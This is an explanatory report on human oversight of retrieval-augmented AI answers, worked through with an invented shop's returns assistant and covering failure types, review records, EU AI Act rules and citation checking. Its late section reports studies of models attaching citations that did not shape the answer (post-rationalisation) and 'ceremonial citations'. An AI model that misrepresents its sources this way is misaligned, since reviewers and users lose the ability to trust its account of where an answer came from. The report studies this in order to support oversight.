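# Human oversight of AI answers drawn from retrieved documents: what a reviewer must see and when to step in

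## How these answers are produced and where a person can step in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the text it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from it. Customer-service assistants and government information services work this way. Human oversight of such a system requires a reviewer, someone other than the person asking, who can approve, correct or stop an answer.

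Lewis and Perez (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They listed two unsolved problems with language models: showing where a statement came from and updating what the model knows. Both still account for much of the method's appeal. A model's knowledge ends with its training, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what it will lack. Further training on those texts requires access to the model's weights, which many suppliers do not give, and can damage its existing abilities. Replacing a page in a searchable collection is far easier. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that 60% of companies' larger language-model systems use some form of retrieval.

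### The shop's returns assistant

Take an invented electronics shop with an assistant of this kind on its website. A customer bought headphones 20 days ago, has opened the box, and asks whether he can return them. Three pages in the shop's collection bear on the question:

- A general returns page from 2024 allows returns within 30 days of purchase.
- A general returns page from 2026 allows 14 days. It replaced the older page, but nobody took the older page out of the collection.
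- A page on audio goods makes an exception for opened items: the shop takes back opened headphones and earphones only if they are faulty.

The customer has mentioned no fault, so the right answer is no, for two separate reasons. A good answer would add that a faulty pair is a different matter. (Consumer law would complicate a real case; the invented shop has only its own policies.)

### From the question to the answer

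Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages, usually called chunks. For each chunk it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, found that very small chunks leave certain questions unanswerable, while long ones bring irrelevant text into the answer. A cut in the wrong place can also remove context. If the shop's software separates the heading "Audio goods" from the rule about opened items beneath it, the chunk with the rule no longer shows which items it covers.

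*GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of October 2025 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a test version of the British government's assistant for public guidance with roughly 100,000 pages split into about 700,000 chunks. The assistant's developers keep the headings above each chunk so that the text remains intelligible, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

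When the customer's message arrives, it may be useless as a search query on its own. "Can I still send them back?", for example, names no product. Many systems therefore have a language model use the earlier conversation to rewrite the message into a query that makes sense alone. Barnett and colleagues did this in a tutoring system for students, who would write things like "Explain this concept further". Suppose the shop's system produces "returns policy headphones 20 days", a reasonable query that leaves out the customer's word "opened". Tang and colleagues point out that a rewriting step cannot detect its own errors. The system still returns an answer, but a weaker one, and there is no record of where the loss occurred.

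The search compares the query with the stored passages. Keyword search matches exact words, which suits product codes and names but misses passages with the same meaning but different wording. Embedding search matches meaning, so it handles paraphrase better. Many systems run both and merge the two lists. Either way, the score measures only similarity to the query. The shop's 2024 and 2026 pages use nearly the same words, so they will score nearly the same even though one of them has lapsed. More generally, the software company Red Hat writes in a blog post that similarity search optimises for closeness, not correctness.

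A second step, called reranking, usually reorders the results with a slower and more precise method. A system can use dates and document types at this step. The Government Digital Service worked with its content specialists to build weights for GOV.UK Chat that move more current and relevant material up the list. A shop that did the same would probably put its 2026 page first, but the 2024 page could easily come second.

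The system then gives the model only the top few passages, partly because the model's input has a limit and partly because models tend to miss material in the middle of long inputs. If the shop's system passes on two passages and the audio page ranks third, the answer will not take the exception into account.

The system then puts the question, the surviving passages and some instructions into a single prompt, and the model writes an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends sending each passage with its source, address and date, and asking the model for a citation with each claim. In the shop's case, a model that receives both general pages without dates has no basis for preferring 14 days to 30. The model can also invent links, since it can produce them in the same way as any other text. The Government Digital Service lists avoiding invented hyperlinks among the gains from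 its work on the instructions. A passage supports a claim if a reader of the passage would conclude that it states the claim. Even a genuine link doesn't establish this, because it shows only which page to open.

Software may check the answer before it is released. Xu and colleagues describe checks at several stages that can block or alter the user's message, the retrieved passages or the finished answer. GOV.UK Chat passes each answer through another language model, which screens it for tone, quality and unwanted advice.

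The sequence described so far is fixed and searches only once, so it cannot recover from a bad query. In newer, "agentic" systems, the model runs the search itself and may try again with different words before it writes. That could recover the lost word "opened". But one answer may then rest on five queries and five sets of results, and a reviewer might need to see them all. Tang and colleagues think a fixed sequence may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions, and a returns question looks simple.

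### Four ways to fail

Retrieval gives the model a better source than its memory, but the answer can still be wrong. When GOV.UK Chat opened to the public in May 2026, LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported 90% accuracy in testing, meaning that about one answer in ten departed from official guidance in some detail. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* gives the same figure. The tax expert Dan Neidle asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme has no upper income limit, when in fact the limit is £100,000.

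Nobody can tell from that reply what went wrong. The passage with the limit may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and left it out. Tang and colleagues make the same complaint about tests that score only the final answer, because such tests don't distinguish evidence the search never found from evidence the model ignored. It helps a reviewer to separate four failures, all of which can occur when the system answers the returns question.

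**The passages lack the answer.** The search finds pages on delivery and repairs, but none of the three returns policies is among the passages selected. The model then gives a 28-day limit that appears nowhere in the shop's documents.

**The passages conflict.** The model receives both general pages, and 20 days falls between their two limits, so the answer is yes under one page and no under the other.

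**The passages are wrong.** Only the 2024 page reaches the model, which correctly reports a 30-day limit that the shop no longer applies.

**The model misuses correct passages.** The model receives both the 2026 page and the audio page but leaves "only if they are faulty" out of its answer, so the customer reads that the shop accepts opened headphones.

New York City's chatbot for business owners produced a real case much like the last of these. Wilkins recounts in *Fight City Hall* that the chatbot gave information about workers' tips and then concluded from it that an employer may take a share of them, which is illegal.

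The boundaries between these failures are not always clear. The lone 2024 page belongs under wrong passages because it gives a definite answer, which the model reports faithfully, but it could also be described as a missing answer because the current rule is absent. One failure can also lead to another. Barnett and colleagues, who divide the process more finely into seven failure points, observed that models often miss an answer that is in the passages when those passages contain contradictions.

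It is useful to separate these failures because they need different repairs. A missing answer calls for a better search or a new page, and a disagreement needs someone with authority to decide which page governs. The shop fixes the wrong passage by deleting the 2024 page, which no change to the model can replace. Misuse requires a correction to the text. Some failures are also easier to see than others. Anyone can find irrelevant passages or a clash between 14 and 30 in the search results, and can detect the missing condition by comparing the answer with the audio page. These checks don't reveal the lapsed page, because the question, passage, answer and citation all agree.

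### Where a person can act

Many services leave the checking to whoever asked the question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that commercial chat providers tell users to verify responses, which blurs the line between user and overseer. The official record for the test version of GOV.UK Chat similarly describes, under the heading of human review, how users can open the linked pages and check. This helps catch misuse of a source, because a customer who opens the audio page will find the condition there. It helps very little with the lapsed page, because the customer who follows the link finds a page that allows 30 days.

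A reviewer on the shop's side can do more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, with interventions ranging from overriding one output to halting the system. For answers drawn from documents, the reviewer can intervene at four practical points.

**Staff can approve every answer before release.** A member of the shop's staff reads each answer and sends it, corrects it or discards it. This puts the reviewer "in the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following a distinction by Baum and Laux, uses that term when the process produces no output without the person's contribution. Approval can keep all four failures from the customer, but only if the reviewer recognises them, which can be hard. For example, a reviewer who sees the 30-day answer beside the 2024 page will find a perfect match, and will stop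 the answer only if they know of the 2026 page or go looking for it.

Approval also takes time. The UK Government (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, accepts that real-time review is not possible for applications that must respond instantly, such as chatbots, and asks for human control at other stages. Reviewers can also come to approve answers out of habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require written reasons from reviewers whether they agree or disagree, and to audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

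**Review of escalated answers only.** Escalation means sending an answer or a question to a reviewer instead of releasing the answer automatically. The shop might escalate whenever the search finds no returns policy or the passages contain two different time limits. The reviewer then has time to check a few cases carefully and can prevent the errors that the escalation rule catches. Everything else goes straight to the customer, including the answer based only on the 2024 page, which looks ordinary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the same difficulty in monitoring autonomous agents, where the reviewer needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one.

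That work calls the person who handles exceptions "on the loop", but the label fits this arrangement loosely. Baum and Laux define a human on the loop as someone outside the normal process who can only prevent, change or override what it produces. Here, an escalated question gets no answer until a reviewer handles it, so the reviewer is as necessary for those questions as under full approval.

**After release, staff check a sample of past answers.** The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that reviewers scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs during a web pilot. Under the UK Government's playbook, reports from users should also prompt a human review. These checks come too late for the customer who has already posted his headphones back because of a wrong answer, but they can reveal patterns.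 If ten answers promise 30 days, for example, staff can trace the error to the lapsed page and delete it so that later customers aren't given the same wrong answer.

Random sampling often misses rare errors. If one answer in 200 contains a particular error, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 61% of the time. A shop can improve those odds by sampling more heavily where mistakes cost more, such as questions about expensive goods. It can also combine the arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests layering them according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

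**Stopping the whole service** prevents all further errors, but it also prevents all correct answers and does nothing about answers already given. It suits faults that are widespread or that nobody yet understands. It also depends on someone being willing to do it. In March 2024, press reports showed New York City's chatbot advising businesses to break the law. Days later, Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the city would leave it online, although the mayor conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas". The city added a notice telling users to double-check the information, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A spokesperson for a new mayor did not confirm plans to take the chatbot down until January 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), and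 the mayor himself presented the move as a way to save money.

That decision came nearly two years after the first reports, so the delay had little to do with detecting the problem. A shop can avoid a similar, smaller delay by deciding in advance who may switch the assistant off, what evidence they need, and where customers' questions will go while it is off.

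## What the reviewer must see of the question and the search

Reviewers need a record of how the system reached each answer, whether they approve answers before release or sample them afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend a software layer that logs every question, every response, and the input and output of each component in between, so that someone can later reconstruct the prompt. Developers need the whole log, but a reviewer needs a readable selection from it, the review record, and choosing what to include is difficult.

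Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for that choice in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They built a system with the usual steps and ran it on DragonBall, a public set of questions on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. For each question, the search returned eight passages, and a reranking step passed five of them to the model. The researchers traced 377 wrong answers by hand to the earliest step that had gone wrong. In 284 of them (75%), the first error occurred before the model started writing, when the system split the documents, searched them or reranked the results.

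That share comes from one system, which the researchers had not tuned. They also attributed each error to the earliest faulty step, which raises the share for early steps. When they split the documents differently and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers to the English questions fell from 832 to 534. Their automated classifier attributed just over half of the remaining errors to the writing of the answer. Even so, a reviewer who sees only an answer and a link can see almost nothing of the steps where many errors begin.

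### Field by field

The record should begin with the question exactly as the person typed it, along with the earlier conversation. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether the answer addresses the question. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the user asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes, and the system replied with her conviction and sentence, which were correct but didn't answer the question.

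The reviewer needs to see the question alongside the query that the system actually used for the search. Without that comparison, a missing word such as "opened" is very hard to notice. Steps other than rewriting can also change a query. In a tax assistant that Xu and colleagues helped to improve, one component sorted each question into a type of scenario and applied a template for that type, while another masked sensitive personal data. The record should include the final query, after all such changes.

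It should also name the collection the system searched and any filters it applied. Some systems choose between sources, and if a shop has separate collections for online and in-store purchases, its system could search the wrong one. A filter can remove passages before ranking, so they don't appear even at the bottom of the list. If the shop's system searches only documents of the type "general policy", it can't find the audio page, however good the query is.

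Access limits have the same effect. Xu and colleagues recommend storing permissions with each entry so that the search applies them, and later checks may remove or mask more passages. If the system noted that it had withheld two passages, for example, the reviewer would at least know that the list is incomplete.

The reviewer should see the passages in rank order with their scores. Reading the passages against the question can often reveal a gap. For example, a user in the DragonBall tests asked about the financing of two companies, and all the top passages concerned only one of them. The scores need more caution, because a low top score suggests that the search found little of use, but a high one shows only similarity to the query. Near-ties also deserve attention, and Xu and colleagues list them among the situations in which a system might ask for human input, along with critical information,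 unusual cases and high uncertainty.

The record should also include passages that the search found but the system then cut. Leung and colleagues describe a question about which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had the longer sentence. The system chose Torres, with four years, and added that its passages did not mention Price's sentence. The search had found the passage with Price's sentence, which was eight years, but the reranking step had placed it too low to reach the model. A reviewer with the full list of search results could have corrected the answer without searching again.

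The reviewer also needs to see each passage's source, owner, version and date. The most useful date is when a policy takes effect, because the date someone loaded the page can make an old policy look new. The owner can say whether the page is still in force. The version matters because a link opens the current page, while the model may have received an older one. Xu and colleagues recommend archiving old versions, which would let a reviewer recover what the model received.

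A passage can also be hard to understand alone, so the reviewer needs some of the text around it. One DragonBall question was what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019. The search found a passage about "this user-friendly platform", but splitting the document into passages had cut off the previous sentence, which identified an online booking platform. The system replied that the documents did not specify the platform, but a reviewer who saw the previous sentence would have had the answer.

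### Which errors the fields expose

Leung and colleagues divide errors into 16 types. The table groups them by the fields a reviewer would need to see to notice them. The counts come from the automated classifier's labels for the 832 wrong answers to English questions.

| Error types | What goes wrong | Fields that expose it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overchunking, context mismatch | The split separates text from the name, heading or sentence that explains it | Surrounding text | 207 |
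| Underchunking | A long passage mixes several topics | Full text of the passage | 32 |
| Missed retrieval | The search does not return a relevant passage | Question beside the list of passages; often a new search as well | 229 |
| Low relevance, semantic drift | The passages share a topic or words with the question but do not answer it | Question, rewritten query, passages and scores | 33 |
| Low recall in reranking | The system finds the right passage but cuts it | Passages found but cut | 53 |
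| Low precision in reranking | Irrelevant passages reach the model | Passages passed on, with ranks | 6 |
| Abstention failure | The model answers although it should decline | Question beside the passages passed on | 6 |
| Fabricated content, parametric overreliance | The model invents material or uses its own knowledge in place of the passages | Passages beside the answer | 38 |
| Misinterpretation, numerical error, chronological inconsistency | The model misreads the passages, or gets a sum or a sequence wrong | Passages beside the answer | 197 |
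| Incomplete answer, contextual misalignment | The answer omits something important or addresses another question | Question and passages beside the answer | 31 |

The counts are rough. On the answers that the researchers also labelled by hand, the classifier matched their choice of step in 57.8% of cases, and its accuracy on the exact error type was 40.3%. Of the 161 errors that the researchers traced to the search, it wrongly attributed 40 to the model's writing. A label such as "writing error" is therefore a poor substitute for the fields themselves, because it could lead a reviewer to reread the answer when the search had failed.

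Three rows involve comparing the answer with its passages. To do this, the reviewer also needs a link from each claim to the passage it came from. The other rows depend mainly on the question and the search.

The table has no row for two faults from the returns example. The researchers tested single questions, so their system could not lose a detail from earlier in a conversation. They also excluded faults in the documents, such as a lapsed policy. The case for showing the conversation, the owner and the date therefore rests on reasoning about how such faults arise, without counts of how common they are.

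### One answer, reviewed twice

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "I bought some earphones from you 20 days ago and I've opened them." He then asks, "Can I still send them back?" The assistant drafts this reply: "Yes. You can return your earphones within 30 days of purchase." A link to the general returns page appears below it.

A reviewer who receives only the reply and the link can open the page and confirm the 30-day limit. That would catch an invented limit, such as 28 days. But the reviewer doesn't know when the customer bought the earphones or that he has opened them, and has no reason to suspect that there is a newer page. On that evidence, the reviewer would reasonably but wrongly approve the reply.

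With the full record, the same reviewer can see both messages and the rewritten query, "returns policy earphones 20 days". The record also shows that the system searched the help pages for online customers, without filtering by date, and passed the top two passages to the model.

| Rank | Passage | Page and date | Owner | Score | Reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Return items within 30 days of purchase." | General returns, 2024 | None listed | 0.91 | Yes |
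| 2 | "… 30 days of purchase. Keep your receipt." | General returns, 2024 | None listed | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | "Return items within 14 days of purchase." | General returns, 2026 | Customer service | 0.89 | No |
| 4 | "We accept opened items only if they are faulty." | Audio goods, 2025 | Audio team | 0.71 | No |

The reviewer can now see several problems. The query omits the word "opened". Both passages that reached the model come from the 2024 page, because the system had split that page into overlapping pieces and two of them filled the available places. The 2026 page scored a hundredth of a point too low to be included. The fourth passage doesn't mention earphones, but the heading above it does, so a reviewer who opens the surrounding text learns that the rule applies. The customer hasn't mentioned a fault, so the reviewer changes the answer to no.

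The cut passages let the reviewer see that the 30-day and 14-day limits conflict, and without the dates the reviewer would have to guess which one governs. The owner's name tells the reviewer whom to ask about removing the 2024 page, which would also prevent the next wrong answer.

### The document that nobody found

Suppose the shop had also run a promotion that month that let customers return any earphones within 60 days, opened or not. The marketing team kept the notice in its own folder, and nobody loaded it into the collection. The right answer is then yes, and the reviewer, despite having good reasons for every step, has replaced a mostly right answer with a wrong one.

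A reviewer cannot tell from a list of retrieved passages which documents the search missed. Leung and colleagues could identify a missed passage because they had the correct answer to every question and knew which document contained it. They gave their classifier the same information. A reviewer in a shop has neither, so they need some way to look for documents that are not in the record.

One way is for the reviewer to run another search with different words and no filters. This works well when the document is in the collection but the query or the way the text was split kept the search from finding it. For example, the search for a DragonBall-style question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons missed the passage with the answer because it referred to "the country" without naming the Philippines. A reviewer who searched for "typhoons Pacific Ocean" would have had a good chance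 of finding it. The promotion notice is harder to find because it is not in the collection, so the reviewer would also have to search the shop's website or shared folders.

The alternative is a list of what the collection should hold. For returns, the shop could list the general policy, the exceptions for each type of product and any current promotions, with an owner and an expiry date for each. A reviewer who sees "August promotion: not loaded" knows that something is missing before reading any passages. The list helps only if someone keeps it up to date, though, and the marketing team that forgot to load the notice could also forget to list it.

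Some of what a reviewer needs may not be written down. Xu and colleagues point out that specialists in law and science know things that no document records, and they propose that a system should be able to consult such people as one of its sources. In the shop, this might mean asking the returns manager whether staff make exceptions for regular customers. The record should then include the manager's reply and its date, so that a later reviewer can see where that part of the answer came from.

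### When one answer takes many searches

A system that runs several searches in a row needs a longer record that shows their order. Xu and colleagues describe Magda Copilot, a research assistant that splits a scientist's question into smaller queries and sends them to different tools. To find enzymes that break down a common plastic, it can start from one known enzyme, look for proteins with similar sequences, and then query a table of their biochemical properties. Where that table has gaps, it examines the proteins' structures. Researchers then test the candidates in experiments.

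If the search for similar sequences misses the best enzyme, the later searches will leave it out too, though each may still look correct when a reviewer reads it alone. The record therefore has to show which earlier result led to each query. It should also include searches that returned nothing or that the system abandoned, and the system's reason for stopping, if it produces one.

Small risks also accumulate across searches. If an answer needs five searches, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing something essential, the chance that at least one will miss something essential is about 41%.

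The system has to save these details as it works. Xu and colleagues warn that the same query can return different documents on different runs, for example because the search uses approximate methods or breaks ties differently. A reviewer who repeats the five searches a week later may not get the same results the system did, even if nobody has changed the collection.

### Time, privacy and permission

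A full record takes a long time to read. Suppose each passage has 100 words and a reviewer reads 240 words a minute. Eight passages take a little over three minutes, and the 40 passages from five searches take nearly 17. A busy shop could not spend that long on every returns question. It could first show the reviewer the question, the query, and each passage's title and date, with the text one click away. It is uncertain whether reviewers would click, and experiments on how information is displayed are a better guide than intuition.

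The shop can also save time by not asking its reviewers to find the cause of each error. Leung and colleagues did the hand labelling themselves because it required expert knowledge of how these systems work. Returns staff only need to recognise that an answer is wrong and pass the record to someone who can trace the fault.

Logs also create a second copy of whatever people type. The customer might write that the earphones gave him an ear infection, which is information about his health and possibly evidence of a fault. Masking that sentence protects his privacy but removes a detail the right answer may depend on. As a compromise, the system could show the reviewer the original message until the answer is decided, and keep only a masked version in the long-term log. aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide to the European rules, advises organisations to define who can access logs and under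 what conditions.

Sometimes the reviewer is not allowed to read an answer's source documents. A business customer of the shop might have a contract with its own returns terms, which ordinary returns staff are not allowed to open. The record could show staff the contract's title, owner and date without the text. They might then notice that the contract has expired, but they could not check whether the answer quotes it correctly. Sending the answer to the customer's account manager would allow a proper check but would mean a longer wait.

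A reviewer with wider access than the customer may also think the search missed a passage that the system correctly withheld, and then copy confidential terms into the corrected answer. Marking which passages the customer may see would help prevent this. Corrections stored for later searches need similar care. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping an expert's input apart from the main collection when it contains confidential information.

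### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but they apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) summarises Annex III as covering certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not every system in those areas. Annex I covers AI in products subject to EU safety legislation, including components that serve a safety function.

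Many document assistants take neither route. The classification depends on the purpose that the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A system intended only for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency does not fulfil a safety function, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The shop's returns assistant would almost certainly not be classed as high-risk, but an assistant that searches job applications to help an employer choose between candidates could well be.

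The amendment also postponed the rules, which apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs change significantly from then on. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

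According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The article does not mention rewritten queries or retrieved passages. It prescribes exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. Those fields include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A document assistant's record would have much the same structure, although the law does not require it.

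According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing an AI system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of that bias. Article 14 does not list the fields that an overseer should see, but it is hard to see how anyone could detect a failed search from an answer and a link alone.

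*Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly those that protect personal data, provide otherwise.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people divide tasks and exercise oversight. By that reasoning, the review record should also include what the reviewer opened, searched for and changed. If a reviewer at the shop found the promotion notice in the marketing folder, a note of that search would keep the next reviewer from sending out the same wrong correction.

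## Checking the generated text against the passages

A complete review record puts the passages beside the answer, but someone still has to compare the two. Skimming for a general likeness isn't enough, because one missing condition can reverse the meaning of an answer. The usual method is to check one claim at a time:

1. Split the answer into claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own.
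2. Find the passage that the system offers for each claim.
3. Decide whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it.
4. Read the passages again for conditions and exceptions that the answer left out.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for headphones he bought from the shop ten days ago and has opened. He doesn't say they are faulty. The shop has deleted its 2024 page, and the search has found the right material. The assistant drafts this reply: "You have 14 days from purchase to return an item, and you will need your receipt. We accept opened headphones. The refund goes to your original payment method. It takes five working days."

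| Claim | Cited page | Text on the page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has 14 days from purchase | General returns, 2026 | "Return items within 14 days of purchase." | Supports the claim |
| The customer needs a receipt | General returns, 2026 | "Bring your receipt." | Supports the claim |
| The shop accepts opened headphones | Audio goods | "We accept opened items only if they are faulty." | Supports it only with a condition that the answer omits |
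| The refund goes to the original payment method | None | "We refund your original payment method." (General returns, 2026) | Supports the claim, but the answer has no citation |
| A refund takes five working days | Delivery | "Standard delivery takes five working days." | Does not settle the claim |

The last row shows how a quick check goes wrong. A reviewer who searches the delivery page for "five working days" will find the phrase, but it isn't about refunds. The page gives no refund time, so the reviewer has to ask someone or delete the sentence. If the page had given ten days for refunds, it would contradict the claim, and the reviewer could correct the number.

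The opened headphones are the costly mistake, since that sentence tells the customer yes when the answer is no.

### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test for support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with whatever level of confidence the people running the check have chosen.

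A claim must make sense by itself before a reviewer can apply the test. "It takes five working days" is unclear by itself, so the reviewer first uses the context to rewrite it as "A refund takes five working days". Otherwise, the delivery page might seem to support the claim.

Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer "not fully attributable" if it had misleading wording, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. "According to the audio page, the shop accepts opened headphones" therefore fails. The test allows some inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, though the reader has to do the subtraction. People will differ over how much inference is too much.

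The raters read the answer and decided whether they could understand it before they saw the source. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial, because readers who have the source in front of them tend to forgive a vague answer and fill its gaps themselves. A review team could easily do the same by reading the answer before opening the passages.

Pairs of trained raters gave the same verdict on whether the source supported the answer 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of two tasks, and the raters agreed with them less often, 78% of the time on one task and 86% on the other. The researchers were usually stricter. In one disputed case, the raters accepted an answer saying that John Mayer had created a charity fund, although the source's sentence about the fund's creation said only "mayer".

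With practice, raters took an average of 73 seconds to rate an answer in a conversation, down from 137 at the start of the main work. At that speed, a reviewer would need about two hours for 100 answers. But those raters had one source document per answer, while the shop's reviewer has to match five claims to three pages.

The raters judged each output as a whole, so one unsupported part made it fail. For summaries, the researchers did this because two statements can each match the source and still mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order. Checking claim by claim can miss this, so a reviewer should then read the whole answer as the customer will.

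### Citation precision and recall

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems that produced quotations along with their answers, so that human raters could judge the answers against evidence. Researchers have since settled on two measures for citations:

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Citation recall = claims whose citations fully support them ÷ all claims that need a citation

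Two of the draft reply's four citations, both to the general returns page, support their claims, so its precision is 50%. Two of its five claims have a citation that fully supports them, so its recall is 40%. Adding the missing citation for the payment method would raise both figures to 60% without changing the wording the customer reads.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters measured precision and recall for search engines that write answers. Average precision was 74.5%. Recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI, so about 41% of what Bing Chat generated and 32% of what NeevaAI generated lacked full support from the citations.

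Precision and recall are both easy to distort. If the reviewer counts "14 days, with a receipt" as one claim with one citation, precision falls to 1/3 and recall to 1/4, although the reply is the same. Trivial citations can raise precision. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a question about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for.

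Neither precision nor recall detects omissions. If the assistant had written only "You have 14 days from purchase to return an item", with its citation, both would be 100%, and the customer would still post back headphones that the shop won't accept. The reviewer can catch the omission only in the fourth step, by reading the passages for exceptions.

### True, supported and used

Three questions about a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the model used that passage.

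A claim can be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it. The shop may well pay refunds in five working days, but the delivery page doesn't show that it does. Rashkin and colleagues tested several kinds of text, including highlights that journalists had written for their own articles on CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters found full support in the article for only 54.1% of the highlights they could understand, though the rest were not necessarily false. A source can also fully support a claim that is no longer true, as the shop's lapsed 2024 page did for a 30-day limit. The AIS test deliberately excludes source quality, so the reviewer has to judge it separately.

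Wallat and colleagues focus on whether the model used the passage. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that happens to match, which they call post-rationalisation. A reader of the finished answer can't tell the difference, because the text and citation are the same either way.

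In a test for post-rationalisation, the model Command-R+ answered questions from Wikipedia with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it without context to another document, which therefore gave no evidence for the answer. When they asked again and the same phrase came up, the model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document was chosen at random. The share was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

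Their abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which overstates the result. The 57% comes from a test of one model on documents the researchers had altered, and is not a rate for ordinary citations. The test does show that the model often attaches a citation because the words match. That is a good reason to read the cited passage, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

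When a reviewer is checking a single reply, it hardly matters whether the model used the retrieved page. If the reply gives 14 days and so does the 2026 page in force, the customer gets the right limit even if the model guessed. But it matters when the page changes. A shop can test this by editing a copy of the page to allow 21 days and asking the question again. If the answer is still 14, the model isn't relying on the page, and future policy changes may not reach customers. Systems that write the answer first and search for citations afterwards fail this test by design.

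### How often citations fail

Recent audits agree that a working link proves little, but their failure rates are not comparable, because they count different things.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to news questions and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. In one answer, Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to the German news programme Tagesschau, but the description did not appear in the cited source. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for citations that give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

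The 31% is a share of whole answers, including those with no sources. Gemini accounts for much of it. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and 42% of them contained no link to specific content. The figures for ChatGPT (24%), Copilot (15%) and Perplexity (15%) average 18%. The questions asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and EBU suggests that this may have prompted Gemini to name broadcasters it had not linked to.

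*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) evaluated individual pairs of claims and citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 cut the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links stayed valid and relevant. The shop's assistant searches once, so the results with a limit of 2 are probably the fairer comparison, though even there about one citation in five did not support its claim.

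These rates may be too harsh. The judge, itself a language model, counted uncertain cases as failures. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

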